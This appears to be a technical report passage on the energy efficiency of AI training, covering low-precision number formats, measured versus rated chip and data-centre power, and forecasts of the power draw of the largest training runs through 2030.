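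A number format that suits new chips can require extra work on older ones. The smaller V4-Flash stores its routed experts in FP4 and most other weights in FP8. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running it on an older AMD chip that has no FP4 circuits, so software has to unpack the weights as the model runs. The paper lists this unpacking among the main overheads on that chip.

NVIDIA has gone further and pretrained large models in 4 bits. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, trained in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens. Training took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly nine times as much as NVIDIA's 12B test. NVIDIA says that, to its knowledge, this is the largest demonstration of stable and accurate NVFP4 training. The recipe is much the same as in the 12B test, with the last 15% of the network again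 kept in higher precision.

NVIDIA used BF16 copies of the model in place of a control run. It made the copies at three points in training and trained each on another 74 billion tokens. The table shows how much higher the 4-bit run's loss was than theirs.

| Switch to BF16 after | Gap over the first 5 billion tokens | Gap over the last 5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion tokens | 0.27% | 0.33% |
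| 10 trillion tokens | 0.28% | 0.34% |
| 16 trillion tokens | 0.25% | 0.03% |

These gaps are much smaller than the 1% to 1.5% in most controlled experiments, but they probably understate the difference. Each copy started from weights trained in 4-bit precision on trillions of tokens, and had less than 0.4% of the full run to recover. In the first two copies, the gap was wider at the end than at the start.

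The 0.03% figure is the least informative because the gap in the third copy closed while the losses of both versions were diverging. Switching to BF16 didn't stop the divergence, so 4-bit arithmetic wasn't sustaining it, though it's unclear from this copy whether earlier 4-bit training had contributed.

According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA again tried a late switch to higher precision with this smaller model. After 19 trillion tokens, it moved a copy of the model to a block-scaled 8-bit format and trained it for another 1.6 trillion. The loss improved but the benchmark scores did not, so NVIDIA trained the final model in NVFP4 throughout. This supports the view that a developer can reasonably accept a small gap in loss, although benchmarks could miss weaker recall of rare facts.

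*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) hints at such a weakness, though in a model run in 4 bits rather than trained in them. Across 13 benchmark scores, the NVFP4 version of Nemotron 3.5 Super averaged only 0.15 percentage points below the BF16 version. But its accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 17.5% to 16.4%. Individual scores moved by up to 2.4 points in either direction, so this drop could be chance.

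Four-bit storage can help training even without 4-bit arithmetic. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) describes a method that stores and sends activations in MXFP4, then converts them to FP8 for the multiplication. On a model with 671 billion parameters, the same size as V3, this reduced peak memory and increased training speed. The paper reports that the model learned about as well as in FP8. The method works on the H100 generation, so developers could save some energy without buying new chips.

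### Chips that model developers commission

Google designs both its chips and its models, but it publishes little about how one shaped the other. Its publications show that co-design can favour things other than narrow number formats. The TPU v5p chips used to train Gemini 2.5 are no faster in 8 bits than in 16, so 8-bit arithmetic couldn't have sped up the multiplications in that run. Jouppi and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 trained across pods in several data centres and that 93% of the training time was productive.

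Other model developers have commissioned chips or helped to design them, and most of the evidence comes from their own announcements. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would design accelerators with the chip company Broadcom and install 10 gigawatts of them by the end of 2029. It claimed that designing its own chips would let it build lessons from its models into the hardware. Anthropic said in 2024 that it was working with Amazon's chip designers on future generations of Trainium. Meta designs its own MTIA chips, but the version on Epoch AI's list was too slow to be practical for a frontier training run.

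Announcements of this kind give capacity in gigawatts or the names of partners, and neither says anything about FLOP per joule.

### How many developers already train in 8 bits

Forecasts of power demand often include 8-bit training as a future efficiency gain. EPRI does this in its higher estimate of efficiency growth, 52% a year, but some developers had already switched to 8-bit training when EPRI published the estimate in 2025.

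| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Format of most multiplications in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | BF16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.7 × 10^24 | FP8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | probably FP8 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2026 | 6.6 × 10^24 | NVFP4 |
| Dory1.0-4B | 2026 | 1.1 × 10^23 | NVFP4 |

Zhao and colleagues say that no large open model had used FP8 for training before V3, which came out about two years after the first H100s. Meta soon followed, saying in April 2025 that it was training Llama 4 Behemoth in FP8 on 32,000 GPUs, at 390 teraFLOP/s each. That is almost the same speed per GPU as in V3's training, and no faster than in Llama 3.1's, which used BF16.

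8-bit training is established among developers that publish their methods, and NVIDIA has moved on to 4 bits. It is less clear whether frontier runs use these formats. Every 8-bit or 4-bit run in the table used less than a tenth of the 10^26 FLOP of a recent frontier run, and the companies behind the largest models rarely disclose their number formats. Google's case shows that a leading developer could still be training on chips with no faster 8-bit mode in 2025.

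How much of the gain from switching to 8-bit training remains depends on where a forecast starts. Epoch AI's projection for 2030 starts from Llama 3.1, which was trained in 16-bit, so it can reasonably include the gain even if some developers have already switched. EPRI's projection starts from training runs in 2025. If those runs already used 8 bits, adding a further doubling counts the same gain twice, and EPRI's lower estimate of 33% a year is the better guide.

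EPRI also cautions that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training may not double efficiency in practice, because utilisation could fall. V3's training supports this, as it achieved less than a fifth of the H800's 8-bit peak. But a developer that still trains in 16 bits when it moves to Rubin could more than double its efficiency by switching, because Rubin's 8-bit peak is 4.4 times its 16-bit peak.

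## Power and energy measured on running systems

A chip's power rating is a poor guide to how much electricity a training run needs. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but a site needs more than twice that capacity for each one, because servers, networking and cooling also use power. In use, however, the equipment draws less than its combined ratings. Measured efficiency gains between chip generations are also smaller than some makers advertise. Google's Ironwood has 5.6 times the peak performance per rated watt of TPU v5p, but energy per operation on Google's machines in use fell only 3.7-fold.

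### From 700 to 1,700 watts per H100

| What the figure covers | Watts per H100 | Multiple of the chip's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU alone | 700 | 1.0 |
| Its share of an eight-GPU server | 1,275 | 1.8 |
| Its share of a large cluster | about 1,500 | 2.1 |
| Its share of the site, by Epoch AI's 2024 estimate | about 1,700 | 2.4 |

A common server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per GPU, according to EPRI. The 575 watts beyond the GPU's own 700 power the general-purpose processors that coordinate the work, the network equipment and the fans. In a large cluster, shared equipment brings the total to about 1,500 watts per GPU. xAI's data centre in Memphis matches this figure, with 150 MW of peak capacity for 100,000 H100s.

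Epoch AI's figure includes a 20% allowance for cooling and power distribution. A 10% allowance would lower the figure to 1,509 watts, so the allowance could account for most of the gap between Epoch AI's estimate and EPRI's.

Two SemiAnalysis analysts, Patel and Nishball (2025), give a higher estimate in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*. They estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, takes 2.46 joules per token in FP8. Their cost figures imply that each GPU processes 728 tokens per second, so each accounts for about 1,800 watts. They assume the cooling of a typical rented data centre, which is probably less efficient than the cooling at the largest AI sites.

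All these figures describe capacity, and actual consumption is lower. Tschand, Raghunath Rajan and colleagues (2024) warn in *MLPerf Power* that ratings for chips and power supplies often grossly overestimate consumption. EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers draw about 70% of their rated power on average. For the eight-GPU server, that is about 890 watts per H100. If the whole site also averaged 70% of its rated power, training Llama 3.1 405B would have taken about 33 GWh, not the 47 GWh calculated from full ratings.

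### How much overhead is left to save

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures the overhead of the building:

PUE = total power of the data centre / power used by its computing equipment

A PUE of 1 would mean that cooling and power distribution use no energy. The industry average fell from 2.2 in 2010 to 1.55 in 2022, and large AI data centres are now at 1.1 to 1.3. The table shows how much power a developer would save by eliminating each kind of overhead.

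| Overhead | Value today | Greatest possible gain | Power saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling and power distribution, Google | PUE of 1.1 | 1.1× | 9% |
| Cooling and power distribution, less efficient AI sites | PUE of 1.3 | 1.3× | 23% |
| Server and network equipment | about 2× the chip's rating | 2× | 50% |
| Unused arithmetic capacity | 40% utilisation | 2.5× | 60% |
| Unused arithmetic capacity | 30% utilisation | 3.3× | 70% |

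EPRI rounds the largest PUE saving to about 20% and uses 2.5 as the limit for utilisation. It equates removing all server overhead with two to three years of normal progress in chips. No developer could remove it all, because the chips need processors to coordinate them and links to carry data. Google's measurements of its own fleet show a similar overhead. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for five TPU models in which the whole machine draws 1.6 to 2.2 times as much power as its TPUs.

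Raising utilisation offers the largest possible saving, but 100% is unattainable because even the best matrix multiplications on an H100 achieve only about 80% of its peak. A run at 40% utilisation could therefore at most double its speed. Busier chips also draw more power. If servers went from 70% to 100% of their rated power while utilisation rose from 40% to 100%, energy per FLOP would fall by a factor of 1.75, compared with 2.5 at constant power. EPRI expects the increase in power to be minor.

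### How the measurements work

Published energy figures differ in where the measurement starts and stops. Few of them concern training.

| Source | Workload | How it obtains power | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Power, inference | Inference | Power analyser connected to the system | Cooling outside the server |
| MLPerf Power, training | Training | Sensors in the servers, estimates for some switches | Cooling outside the server, separate storage |
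| ML.ENERGY | Inference | GPU energy readings | Everything except the GPUs |
| Patel and Nishball | Training | Estimated for the whole site | Nothing, but no meter |
| Google's fleet | Training and inference | Measured machine power plus cooling | Network and separate storage |

MLPerf Power comes from a consortium of more than 20 organisations, including NVIDIA, Google and Meta. For inference, a second computer synchronises its clock with the system under test, starts the workload and records readings from an approved power analyser for at least 60 seconds. Operators use a trial run to find the highest current and voltage, then set the analyser to a narrower, more accurate range. Efficiency is measured in samples processed per joule.

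The training benchmark relies on sensors already in the equipment, because putting a separate meter on every server in a cluster of 10,000 GPUs is impractical. Software adds up each server's power from the start to the end of training, then adds the switches' power. Air-cooled servers are at a disadvantage because the total includes their fans but not the building's liquid cooling.

ML.ENERGY, a project based at the University of Michigan, covers only GPUs. In *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), Chung, Wu and colleagues used it to test 46 models in 1,858 configurations on H100s and B200s. For language models, they waited until the server was handling as many requests at once as its settings allowed, then divided the GPUs' energy by the number of tokens generated. The project warned in The ML.ENERGY Newsletter in March 2026 that GPU energy is hard to measure accurately in short tests or in trials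 run in quick succession.

### Better software on the same chips

Software updates can save as much energy as moving to a new generation of chips. On 128 H100s training GPT-3, utilisation in BF16 rose from 34% to 54% during 2024, which Patel and Nishball attribute entirely to NVIDIA's software. Engineers wrote faster matrix multiplication routines and set aside fewer of each GPU's processing units for communication. Training became 57% faster, which means it used 36% less energy per token if power stayed the same. In FP8, utilisation rose from 29.5% to 39.5%.

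MLPerf Power's inference data show a smaller version of the same effect. Tschand and colleagues compared entries with identical hardware in successive versions of the benchmark. Efficiency improved in 89% of cases, and by more than half in 18% of them. Two language models, GPT-J and Llama 2, gained more than 100-fold in about a year. No chip rating rose nearly that fast, so the early entries were probably far below what the hardware could do.

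Energy per operation also depends on how many chips share a job. MLPerf Power's 12 training results include fine-tuning Llama 2 70B at three cluster sizes. Using 64 times as many accelerators cut the time by 93% but raised total energy 3.8-fold. Accelerator-hours rose about 4.5-fold, so each accelerator drew roughly 15% less power on average, presumably because it spent more time waiting. The job was small for so many chips. The increase in energy is much smaller when developers enlarge the batch along with the cluster. Patel and Nishball's figures for Llama 3 70B in FP8 show about 7% more energy per token on 2,048 H100s than on 64.

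### From H100 to B200

The B200 is rated at about 1.6 times the H100's efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic, and the measured gain in language model inference is close to that. Chung and colleagues compared the most efficient configurations of each GPU that met the same limit on response time. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median reduction of 35%, equivalent to 1.54 times the efficiency.

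Individual results ranged from 53% more energy to 82% less. The B200's larger memory helps with big models because they can run on fewer GPUs, with less communication between GPUs, but small models leave much of that memory unused. The median energy saving was only 15% for generating images and 4% for video.

These are inference results, and training could differ in either direction. Training keeps the arithmetic circuits busier, so a comparison based on peak speed fits it better, but it also depends on links between thousands of GPUs. Patel and Nishball reported in August 2025 that no developer had yet completed a large training run on the GB200 NVL72, partly because the links between its 72 GPUs were unreliable.

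### From 16 bits to 8

The H100's rated efficiency doubles when it switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. Running systems gain less.

| Evidence | Workload | Efficiency in 8 bits relative to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 specifications | Peak arithmetic | 2.0× |
| Tschand and colleagues, BERT at high accuracy | Inference, whole system | about 1.7× |
| Patel and Nishball, GPT-3 | Training, estimated power | 1.48× |
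| Chung and colleagues, 65–256 requests at once | Inference, GPU only | 1.12× (median) |
| Chung and colleagues, 8–16 requests at once | Inference, GPU only | 0.77× (median) |

The benchmark tests BERT, an older language model, with two accuracy targets, 99% and 99.9% of the model's original accuracy. Entries met the 99% target with 8-bit integers, but the 99.9% target used to require FP16, which was about half as efficient. With FP8, entries at the 99.9% target reached about 85% of the efficiency of those at the 99% target.

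FP8 uses more energy than BF16 when a server handles only a few requests at once, because converting numbers takes extra work and the faster arithmetic circuits sit idle most of the time until data arrives. Training processes millions of tokens in each step, so it is more like a server handling many requests.

The training figure of 1.48 is uncertain because Patel and Nishball seem to have assumed that the chips draw the same power in BF16 and FP8. They estimate 3.63 joules per token in BF16 and 2.46 in FP8, and the ratio of these estimates almost exactly matches the difference in speed. The saving is larger than reported if the chips draw less power in FP8, and smaller if they draw more.

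### Why Ironwood's measured gain is 3.7, not 5.6

Google reports carbon emissions, not energy, but the two are easy to convert. For the electricity a chip uses, Jouppi and colleagues give the relationship

carbon per FLOP = carbon per unit of electricity / measured FLOP per unit of electricity

Huang and Patterson (2026), in *AI infrastructure efficiency*, report that emissions fell from 712 grams per 10^18 FLOP on TPU v5p to 195 on Ironwood, without credit for purchases of carbon-free power. They applied Google's average carbon intensity for 2024 to every chip, so energy per FLOP fell by the same factor of about 3.7. If they had used the carbon intensity of each chip's local grid, the emissions ratio would partly reflect where Google installed the chips.

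This figure is based on work the chips actually did, so it is closer to practice than performance per rated watt, which assumes chips run at 100% of their peak. Google's counters record the FLOP each chip completes in every five-minute interval, and the energy includes the host processor, cooling and idle periods. An idle machine still draws about 60% of its average power. Schneider and colleagues' earlier data imply that the average v5p did about 100 teraFLOP/s, or 22% of its peak.

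Number formats make the comparison harder. The rated gain of 5.6 uses Ironwood's FP8 rating, and the gain in BF16 alone is about 2.8. Google's counters count 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so the measured gain of 3.7 depends on the mix of formats run on each chip, and some of it may come from more use of FP8.

Another possible explanation is that Ironwood runs further below its rated power than v5p does. Huang and Patterson report that an Ironwood chip did five times as many useful FLOP in BF16 as a v5p. Combined with the 3.7-fold gain, this suggests that power per chip rose about 1.4-fold, while rated power rose 1.8-fold. Google doesn't publish the mix of formats, so it's unclear how much each explanation contributes.

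Measured gains can also exceed rated ones. TPU v5p is 6% more efficient than v4 by its ratings, but 11% to 17% more efficient in Google's fleet. Results for the same chip change over time. Total emissions per FLOP on the smaller TPU v5e, including manufacturing, fell 43% between October 2024 and January 2026, mainly because average utilisation rose by 72%. Comparisons between generations are therefore safest when both measurements come from the same month, as they do for v5p and Ironwood. Those two measurements cover one month of Google's mixed workload, so they don't measure the gain in any particular training run.

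### Testing the makers' headline claims

The same checks help with larger claims: whether the comparison is about training, whether both chips use the same number format, and whether anyone measured the power.

| Claim | Advertised gain | Closer comparison |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B200 over H100, particular inference workloads | 25× | 1.6× rated in 16 bits, 1.5× measured in language model inference |
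| NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 over H100 generation, mixture-of-experts inference | up to 50× | about 1.4× rated in 16 bits |
| Google Ironwood over TPU v5p, peak per rated watt | 5.6× | 2.8× rated in BF16, 3.7× measured |
| Google Ironwood over Trillium (TPU v6e) | 2× | about 1.7× in measured carbon per FLOP |

EPRI mentions NVIDIA's claim of a 25-fold efficiency gain but argues that peak performance is the right basis for large training runs because developers tune those runs heavily. Narrower number formats explain only part of the claimed gain. The B200 in 4-bit arithmetic has 3.2 times the rated efficiency of the H100 in 8-bit, which leaves a factor of about 8 unexplained.

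Differences in how servers group requests could account for much of the rest. Chung and colleagues found that handling more requests at once cut energy per token three- to five-fold on the same GPU. If a test requires fast responses, an older system may have to use small, inefficient batches while a newer one can use large ones. The advertised ratio then includes the effect of batch size as well as the improvement in the chip. Training uses large batches on either chip, so it gains little from the batch-size effect.

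The 50-fold figure comes from NVIDIA's *Produce a report comparing accelerator architectures from the top chip makers* (2026). It is a maximum for one type of model running on the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked B300 GPUs. The B300's rated efficiency in 4-bit arithmetic is 4.5 times the H100's in 8-bit, so other differences would have to account for the remaining factor of 11.

The more modest claim in Google's *Ironwood* announcement, that the chip delivers twice Trillium's performance per watt, is better supported. In January 2026, total emissions per 10^18 FLOP were 125 grams for Trillium and about 72 grams for Ironwood, a 1.7-fold improvement. This is only a rough check on the claim, because the totals include manufacturing and Google uses the two chips for different work.

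## Forecasts of the power draw of the largest training runs

The largest training run of 2030 will need between 4 and 16 gigawatts (GW), according to the main published forecasts, compared with about 150 megawatts (MW) in early 2025. Most of the range comes from uncertainty about how quickly developers will scale up training. Narrower number formats could lower the 2030 figure by a little more than half at best, and possibly not at all. Any reduction would also require developers to respond by buying fewer chips instead of training larger models.

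### How the forecasts work

Epoch AI based its 2024 forecast on Llama 3.1 405B and its 27 MW. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would take 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 5,000 times as many as Llama. Epoch AI then divided by the gains it expected from better chips, 8-bit arithmetic and longer runs:

27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) = 5.6 GW

Epoch AI rounds this to 6 GW. The factor of 3 comes from assuming that training runs lengthen by 20% a year, from Llama's 72 days to about 216. The run would need 17 GW if it still lasted 72 days, or 11 GW without the switch to 8 bits. If the switch gave only the 1.58-fold speed-up that NVIDIA measured, rather than a full doubling, the run would need 7.1 GW.

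In 2025, Epoch AI prepared a more detailed forecast for EPRI, which uses annual growth rates:

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

Suppose training compute keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, as it has since 2018 (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9), while energy efficiency improves by 33% to 52% a year and training runs lengthen by 10% to 20% a year. Power draw then grows 2.9-fold a year with the slowest gains in efficiency and duration, or 4.2 / (1.33 × 1.1), and 2.3-fold a year with the fastest, or 4.2 / (1.52 × 1.2).

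EPRI's published range comes from a simulation that draws the three rates at random many times. The median result is 2.6-fold growth a year, and the middle 80% of results lie between 2.2-fold and 2.9-fold. Treating all three input ranges as 90% intervals reproduces these figures. Under that assumption, about four-fifths of the variance comes from compute growth.

The forecast in gigawatts also depends on the starting point. EPRI gives its baseline as around 100 MW in early 2025, but its trend line is at about 80 MW, and only the lower value reproduces the published range of 4 to 16 GW.

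| Power in early 2025 | 2.2× a year | 2.6× a year | 2.9× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 MW (trend line) | 4.1 GW | 9.5 GW | 16.4 GW |
| 100 MW (stated baseline) | 5.2 GW | 11.9 GW | 20.5 GW |
| 150 MW (xAI's Grok 3) | 7.7 GW | 17.8 GW | 30.8 GW |

*Power draw of the largest training run in early 2030.*

A forecast that starts from Grok 3, the largest run at the time, may be too high because record runs tend to be ahead of the trend. The date matters as much as the starting point. These values are for the beginning of 2030, and another year of growth would raise the range to 9–48 GW.

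The power draw of frontier training runs has grown 2.2-fold a year since 2018. If that trend continued, it would reach about 4 GW in 2030, which is below EPRI's median forecast. Over that period, developers held power down by lengthening their runs by around 50% a year. Many runs now take about 100 days, and EPRI expects run length to grow more slowly. It cites an estimate that no run should last longer than 14 or 15 months, because a competitor could start later with better chips and algorithms and finish at the same time with a better model.

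Developers who can't lengthen their runs might build larger clusters, as the forecast assumes, or accept slower growth in compute. Epoch AI therefore presents the historical trend alongside the main forecast. It did not model in detail whether anyone could supply this much power by 2030.

### The largest supercomputer is not the largest run

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) forecasts the power needed by the largest AI supercomputer rather than the largest training run. In its dataset of about 500 systems, the power requirements of the leading ones doubled roughly every year between 2019 and 2025, and the largest system's requirement rose from 13 MW to 300 MW. By June 2030, the leading supercomputer would need 9 GW and contain 2 million chips, which would cost $200 billion including supporting hardware. The 9 GW figure corresponds to a doubling every 13 months, while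 a doubling every 12 months would give 11 GW.

One training run may need much less power than the whole system draws. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned systems consistently had about ten times the performance the largest training runs required. If that ratio held in 2030, the largest run would need about 0.9 GW, well below EPRI's range.

The ratio is an unreliable guide. For example, EPRI estimates that Grok 3's training used roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP over perhaps 120 days. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, that would take about 98,000 H100s, nearly all of the 100,000 that xAI's Colossus data centre had at the time. Some of the tenfold margin also comes from rating each machine by its fastest number format, even if developers trained in a slower one.

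The supercomputer forecast by Pilz and colleagues extends the power trend directly, so a more efficient chip or number format would let the machine do more computation but leave the 9 GW forecast unchanged. In EPRI's formula, by contrast, doubling efficiency halves the power.

Epoch AI produced the 2024 forecast and prepared EPRI's, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* has four authors, three of whom were affiliated with Epoch AI. The similar results are therefore not independent confirmation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the range of 4 to 16 GW. It adds that the power infrastructure under construction in the United States is probably enough for training runs on the scale of 10 GW.

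### How much number formats change the 2030 figure

To isolate the effect of number formats, suppose that compute grows 4.2-fold a year, duration by 15% and chip efficiency by 33% in any given format. Power then grows 2.75-fold a year, from 80 MW in early 2025 to 12.5 GW in early 2030. The table divides the 2030 figure by the gain from switching formats. The gains, except for the full doublings, come from the speed-ups and training costs estimated earlier for current chips.

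| Change of format by 2030 | Gain | Power in 2030 | Delay in reaching any power level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 12.5 GW | none |
| One full doubling | 2 | 6.2 GW | 8 months |
| Two full doublings | 4 | 3.1 GW | 16 months |
| 16 bits to 8, NVIDIA's measured speed-up | 1.58 | 7.9 GW | 5 months |
| 16 bits to 4, finishing in BF16 | 1.75–1.90 | 6.6–7.1 GW | 7–8 months |
| 16 bits to 4, accepting a higher loss | 2.10–2.35 | 5.3–5.9 GW | 9–10 months |
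| 8 bits to 4, finishing in BF16 | 1.11–1.20 | 10.4–11.3 GW | 1–2 months |
| 8 bits to 4, accepting a higher loss | 1.33–1.49 | 8.4–9.4 GW | 3–5 months |
| 8 bits to 4, making up the loss with more training | 0.83–1.22 | 10–15 GW | about zero |

The last three rows apply if frontier developers were already training in 8 bits in early 2025. In that case, moving to 4 bits lowers the 2030 figure by at most a third.

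Because a change of format is a one-time gain, even a full doubling of efficiency postpones any given power level by only eight months.

The table may understate the benefit for a developer who would otherwise stay in 16 bits. Since the H100, the 16-bit efficiency of NVIDIA's chips has grown by only about 12% a year, not 33%. At that rate, the 2030 run would need about 30 GW. The 16-bit efficiency of whole sites has grown faster, at roughly 29% a year, and at that rate the run would need 14.5 GW. Chip makers now put most of their new capacity into narrow formats, so the 33% growth in efficiency may depend on developers adopting them.

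Compute growth still affects the result more than any choice of format. Raising it from 3.6-fold to 4.9-fold a year multiplies 2030 power by 4.7. Starting from 150 MW instead of 80 MW multiplies it by 1.9. Assuming that chip efficiency grows 26% a year instead of 40% multiplies it by 1.7, and assuming that training duration grows 10% a year instead of 20% multiplies it by 1.5.

### The forecasts compared with sites in late 2026

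AI companies have built sites faster than the supercomputer trend implied. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the size of each site from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. It ranks sites by IT power, the capacity needed for the computing hardware. The forecasts also include cooling and power distribution, so they should be compared with the power of the whole facility. To estimate this, Epoch AI by default multiplies IT power by 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others.

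| Site | IT power, November 2026 | Whole facility, by the default multipliers | Planned IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 1,240 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 946 MW | 1,320 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,150 MW | not among the five largest |

New Carlisle is the largest by IT power, but Colossus 2 may need more power in total. The ranking is uncertain because Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time.

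Pilz and colleagues' trend puts the leading machine at 600 MW in June 2026 and about 800 MW by November. The largest sites now have around 1,200 to 1,300 MW, about 1.6 times the trend, which would not have reached that level until 2027. The gap is only somewhat larger than the margin of error, and the definitions also differ. Epoch AI counts buildings up to roughly 10 km apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them, while Pilz and colleagues count systems on a single campus that can support large-scale training.

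The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. That is growth of about 2.3 times a year, near the low end of EPRI's growth range for single training runs.

Computing capacity has grown faster than power. Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold growth a year. Dividing this by the 2.3-fold annual growth in power implies that the leading sites became about 43% more efficient each year. The doubling times for capacity and power are given in whole months, so rounding alone allows anything from 26% to 63%. The 43% estimate is close to the 38% annual growth in 8-bit efficiency from the H100 to Rubin.

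If training runs also lengthened by 15% a year, the compute available for a run at the largest site would grow about 3.8-fold a year. That is slightly below the 4.2-fold trend but within its interval, so construction of new sites is roughly keeping pace with the forecast.

### What single runs use

EPRI's growth rates imply that the largest run in November 2026 would need about 340 to 570 MW. Each of the three sites in the table could power two such runs at once, but some or all of that power may go to other work. Epoch AI says that AI companies currently divide their power roughly equally between training, experiments and serving finished models. The company using a site can also change. Epoch AI's data list Anthropic as the user of the original Colossus, which xAI built to train Grok.

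The highest public estimate for a single training run, from 2025, is EPRI's figure of around 150 MW each for Grok 3 and Grok 4. That is about seven times the 22 MW EPRI estimates for GPT-4 in early 2023. This growth of 2.6-fold a year matches the median of EPRI's forecast, but a rate based on two data points is weak evidence.

Later estimates for single runs are close to EPRI's 1 to 2 GW for 2028, but they extend the same trends. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that the largest run around the end of 2027 could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s. B200s would need about 2.2 GW to supply that much 16-bit performance, at roughly 2,000 watts each including overhead. Based on NVIDIA's site plan, Rubin GPUs would need about 1.5 GW in 16 bits or 0.7 GW in 8 bits.

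Ostrovsky's overview from July 2026 suggests slower growth, putting recent frontier runs at around 10^26 FLOP. If compute had grown 4.2-fold a year since Grok 3, the largest run by then would have taken about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, thirty times as much. Ostrovsky's figure is a round number for frontier runs in general, not an estimate of the largest. Still, the growth of sites doesn't show that runs have grown at the same rate, because companies may be using the new capacity for experiments and for serving users.

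### Beyond one site

The power capacity of the largest single site may soon grow more slowly. If it kept doubling every 10 months, it would reach about 3.6 GW of IT power by mid-2028. The largest project that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, is due to reach 2.263 GW by then, a doubling every 16 months. Epoch AI counts projects only once construction has started, and new sites can open within two years, so a larger one could still appear by late 2028.

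Company plans have predicted site capacity with mixed accuracy. In 2025, EPRI listed Abilene at 1.2 GW by 2026, and the site had almost reached that size by November, up from 0.3 GW in April. EPRI marked the full-scale Wisconsin campus as possibly cancelled or delayed, but it is now the largest planned site. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that frontier runs would need 5 GW by 2027, spread over a network of sites. No single site on Epoch AI's list has half that much IT power in its final plans.

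The median forecast for early 2030, 9.5 GW, is about three and a half times the planned capacity of the whole Wisconsin facility. Developers would probably have to spread a run of that size over several sites. Google has already trained Gemini models across data centres in more than one metropolitan area. Sevilla and Troynikov (2025), in a report listed on Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page, describe a possible 10 GW run spread across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. They expect developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

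Spreading a training run across several sites reduces the load on each local grid but doesn't reduce the total power the run needs. EPRI notes that delays between distant sites make training less efficient, so the total may increase.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how much power one company could bring together for a single training run by 2030. It expected American data centres to reach 90 GW, with 60 GW for uses other than AI. If the leading company had a third of the remaining 30 GW and devoted 80% of its share to one run, that run would have 8 GW. The uncertainty range was 2 to 45 GW.

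That starting estimate of 30 GW now looks low. Worldwide AI capacity reached about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI, with much of it in the United States. EPRI had assumed only 10 GW worldwide for 2025, rising to more than 100 GW by 2030, about half of it in the United States.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of forecasters that supports EPRI's American total. In their median scenario, AI uses 7.4% of American electricity at the end of 2030. At the country's 2023 level of generation, that is about 35 GW on average, or 50 GW of capacity if AI servers draw 70% of their rated power.

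On EPRI's figures, the largest training run used about 1% of the world's AI capacity in early 2025 and would use nearly 10% in 2030. The largest run's power draw grows 2.6-fold a year, while total capacity grows by 60% to 70%. At those rates, one run would take up all the world's AI capacity by about 2035, so growth in training power must slow before then, whatever happens to chip efficiency.

### Lower power or more compute?

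In economics, rebound is the part of an efficiency saving that is lost because people use more of what has become cheaper. A developer whose chips become twice as efficient can halve the power of its next run or make the run twice as large with the same power. The forecasts in the table of number formats assume no rebound.

EPRI warns that its three growth rates may not be independent. A breakthrough in efficiency could speed up compute growth instead of slowing power growth, especially if power is what limits the size of runs. Lower precision makes faster compute growth more likely because it increases the work done per chip as well as per watt. A developer that switches from 16 to 8 bits can therefore train a larger model without buying more chips.

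Pilz and colleagues estimate that the power requirements of leading AI supercomputers doubled annually from 2019 to 2025, even though the machines became 34% more efficient each year. Better training methods have not visibly slowed this growth either. EPRI notes that every large American cloud company announced substantial increases in AI investment for 2025 after DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model.

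Compute, efficiency and power all grew at fairly steady rates, so these records don't prove that efficiency caused the growth. They fit two explanations equally well. Developers may have aimed for about four times as much compute each year and used whatever power that required, or they may have doubled their power and spending each year and used whatever compute that provided. Efficiency gains lower power only under the first explanation.

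EPRI gives an argument that developers size training runs to meet a compute target. Larger runs need more training data and preliminary experiments at scale, so developers can't immediately use a sudden gain in efficiency to train with more compute. Compute growth has also stayed close to 4.2-fold a year through many changes in the industry. A more efficient chip might therefore reduce the power draw of the next run, at least in the short term.

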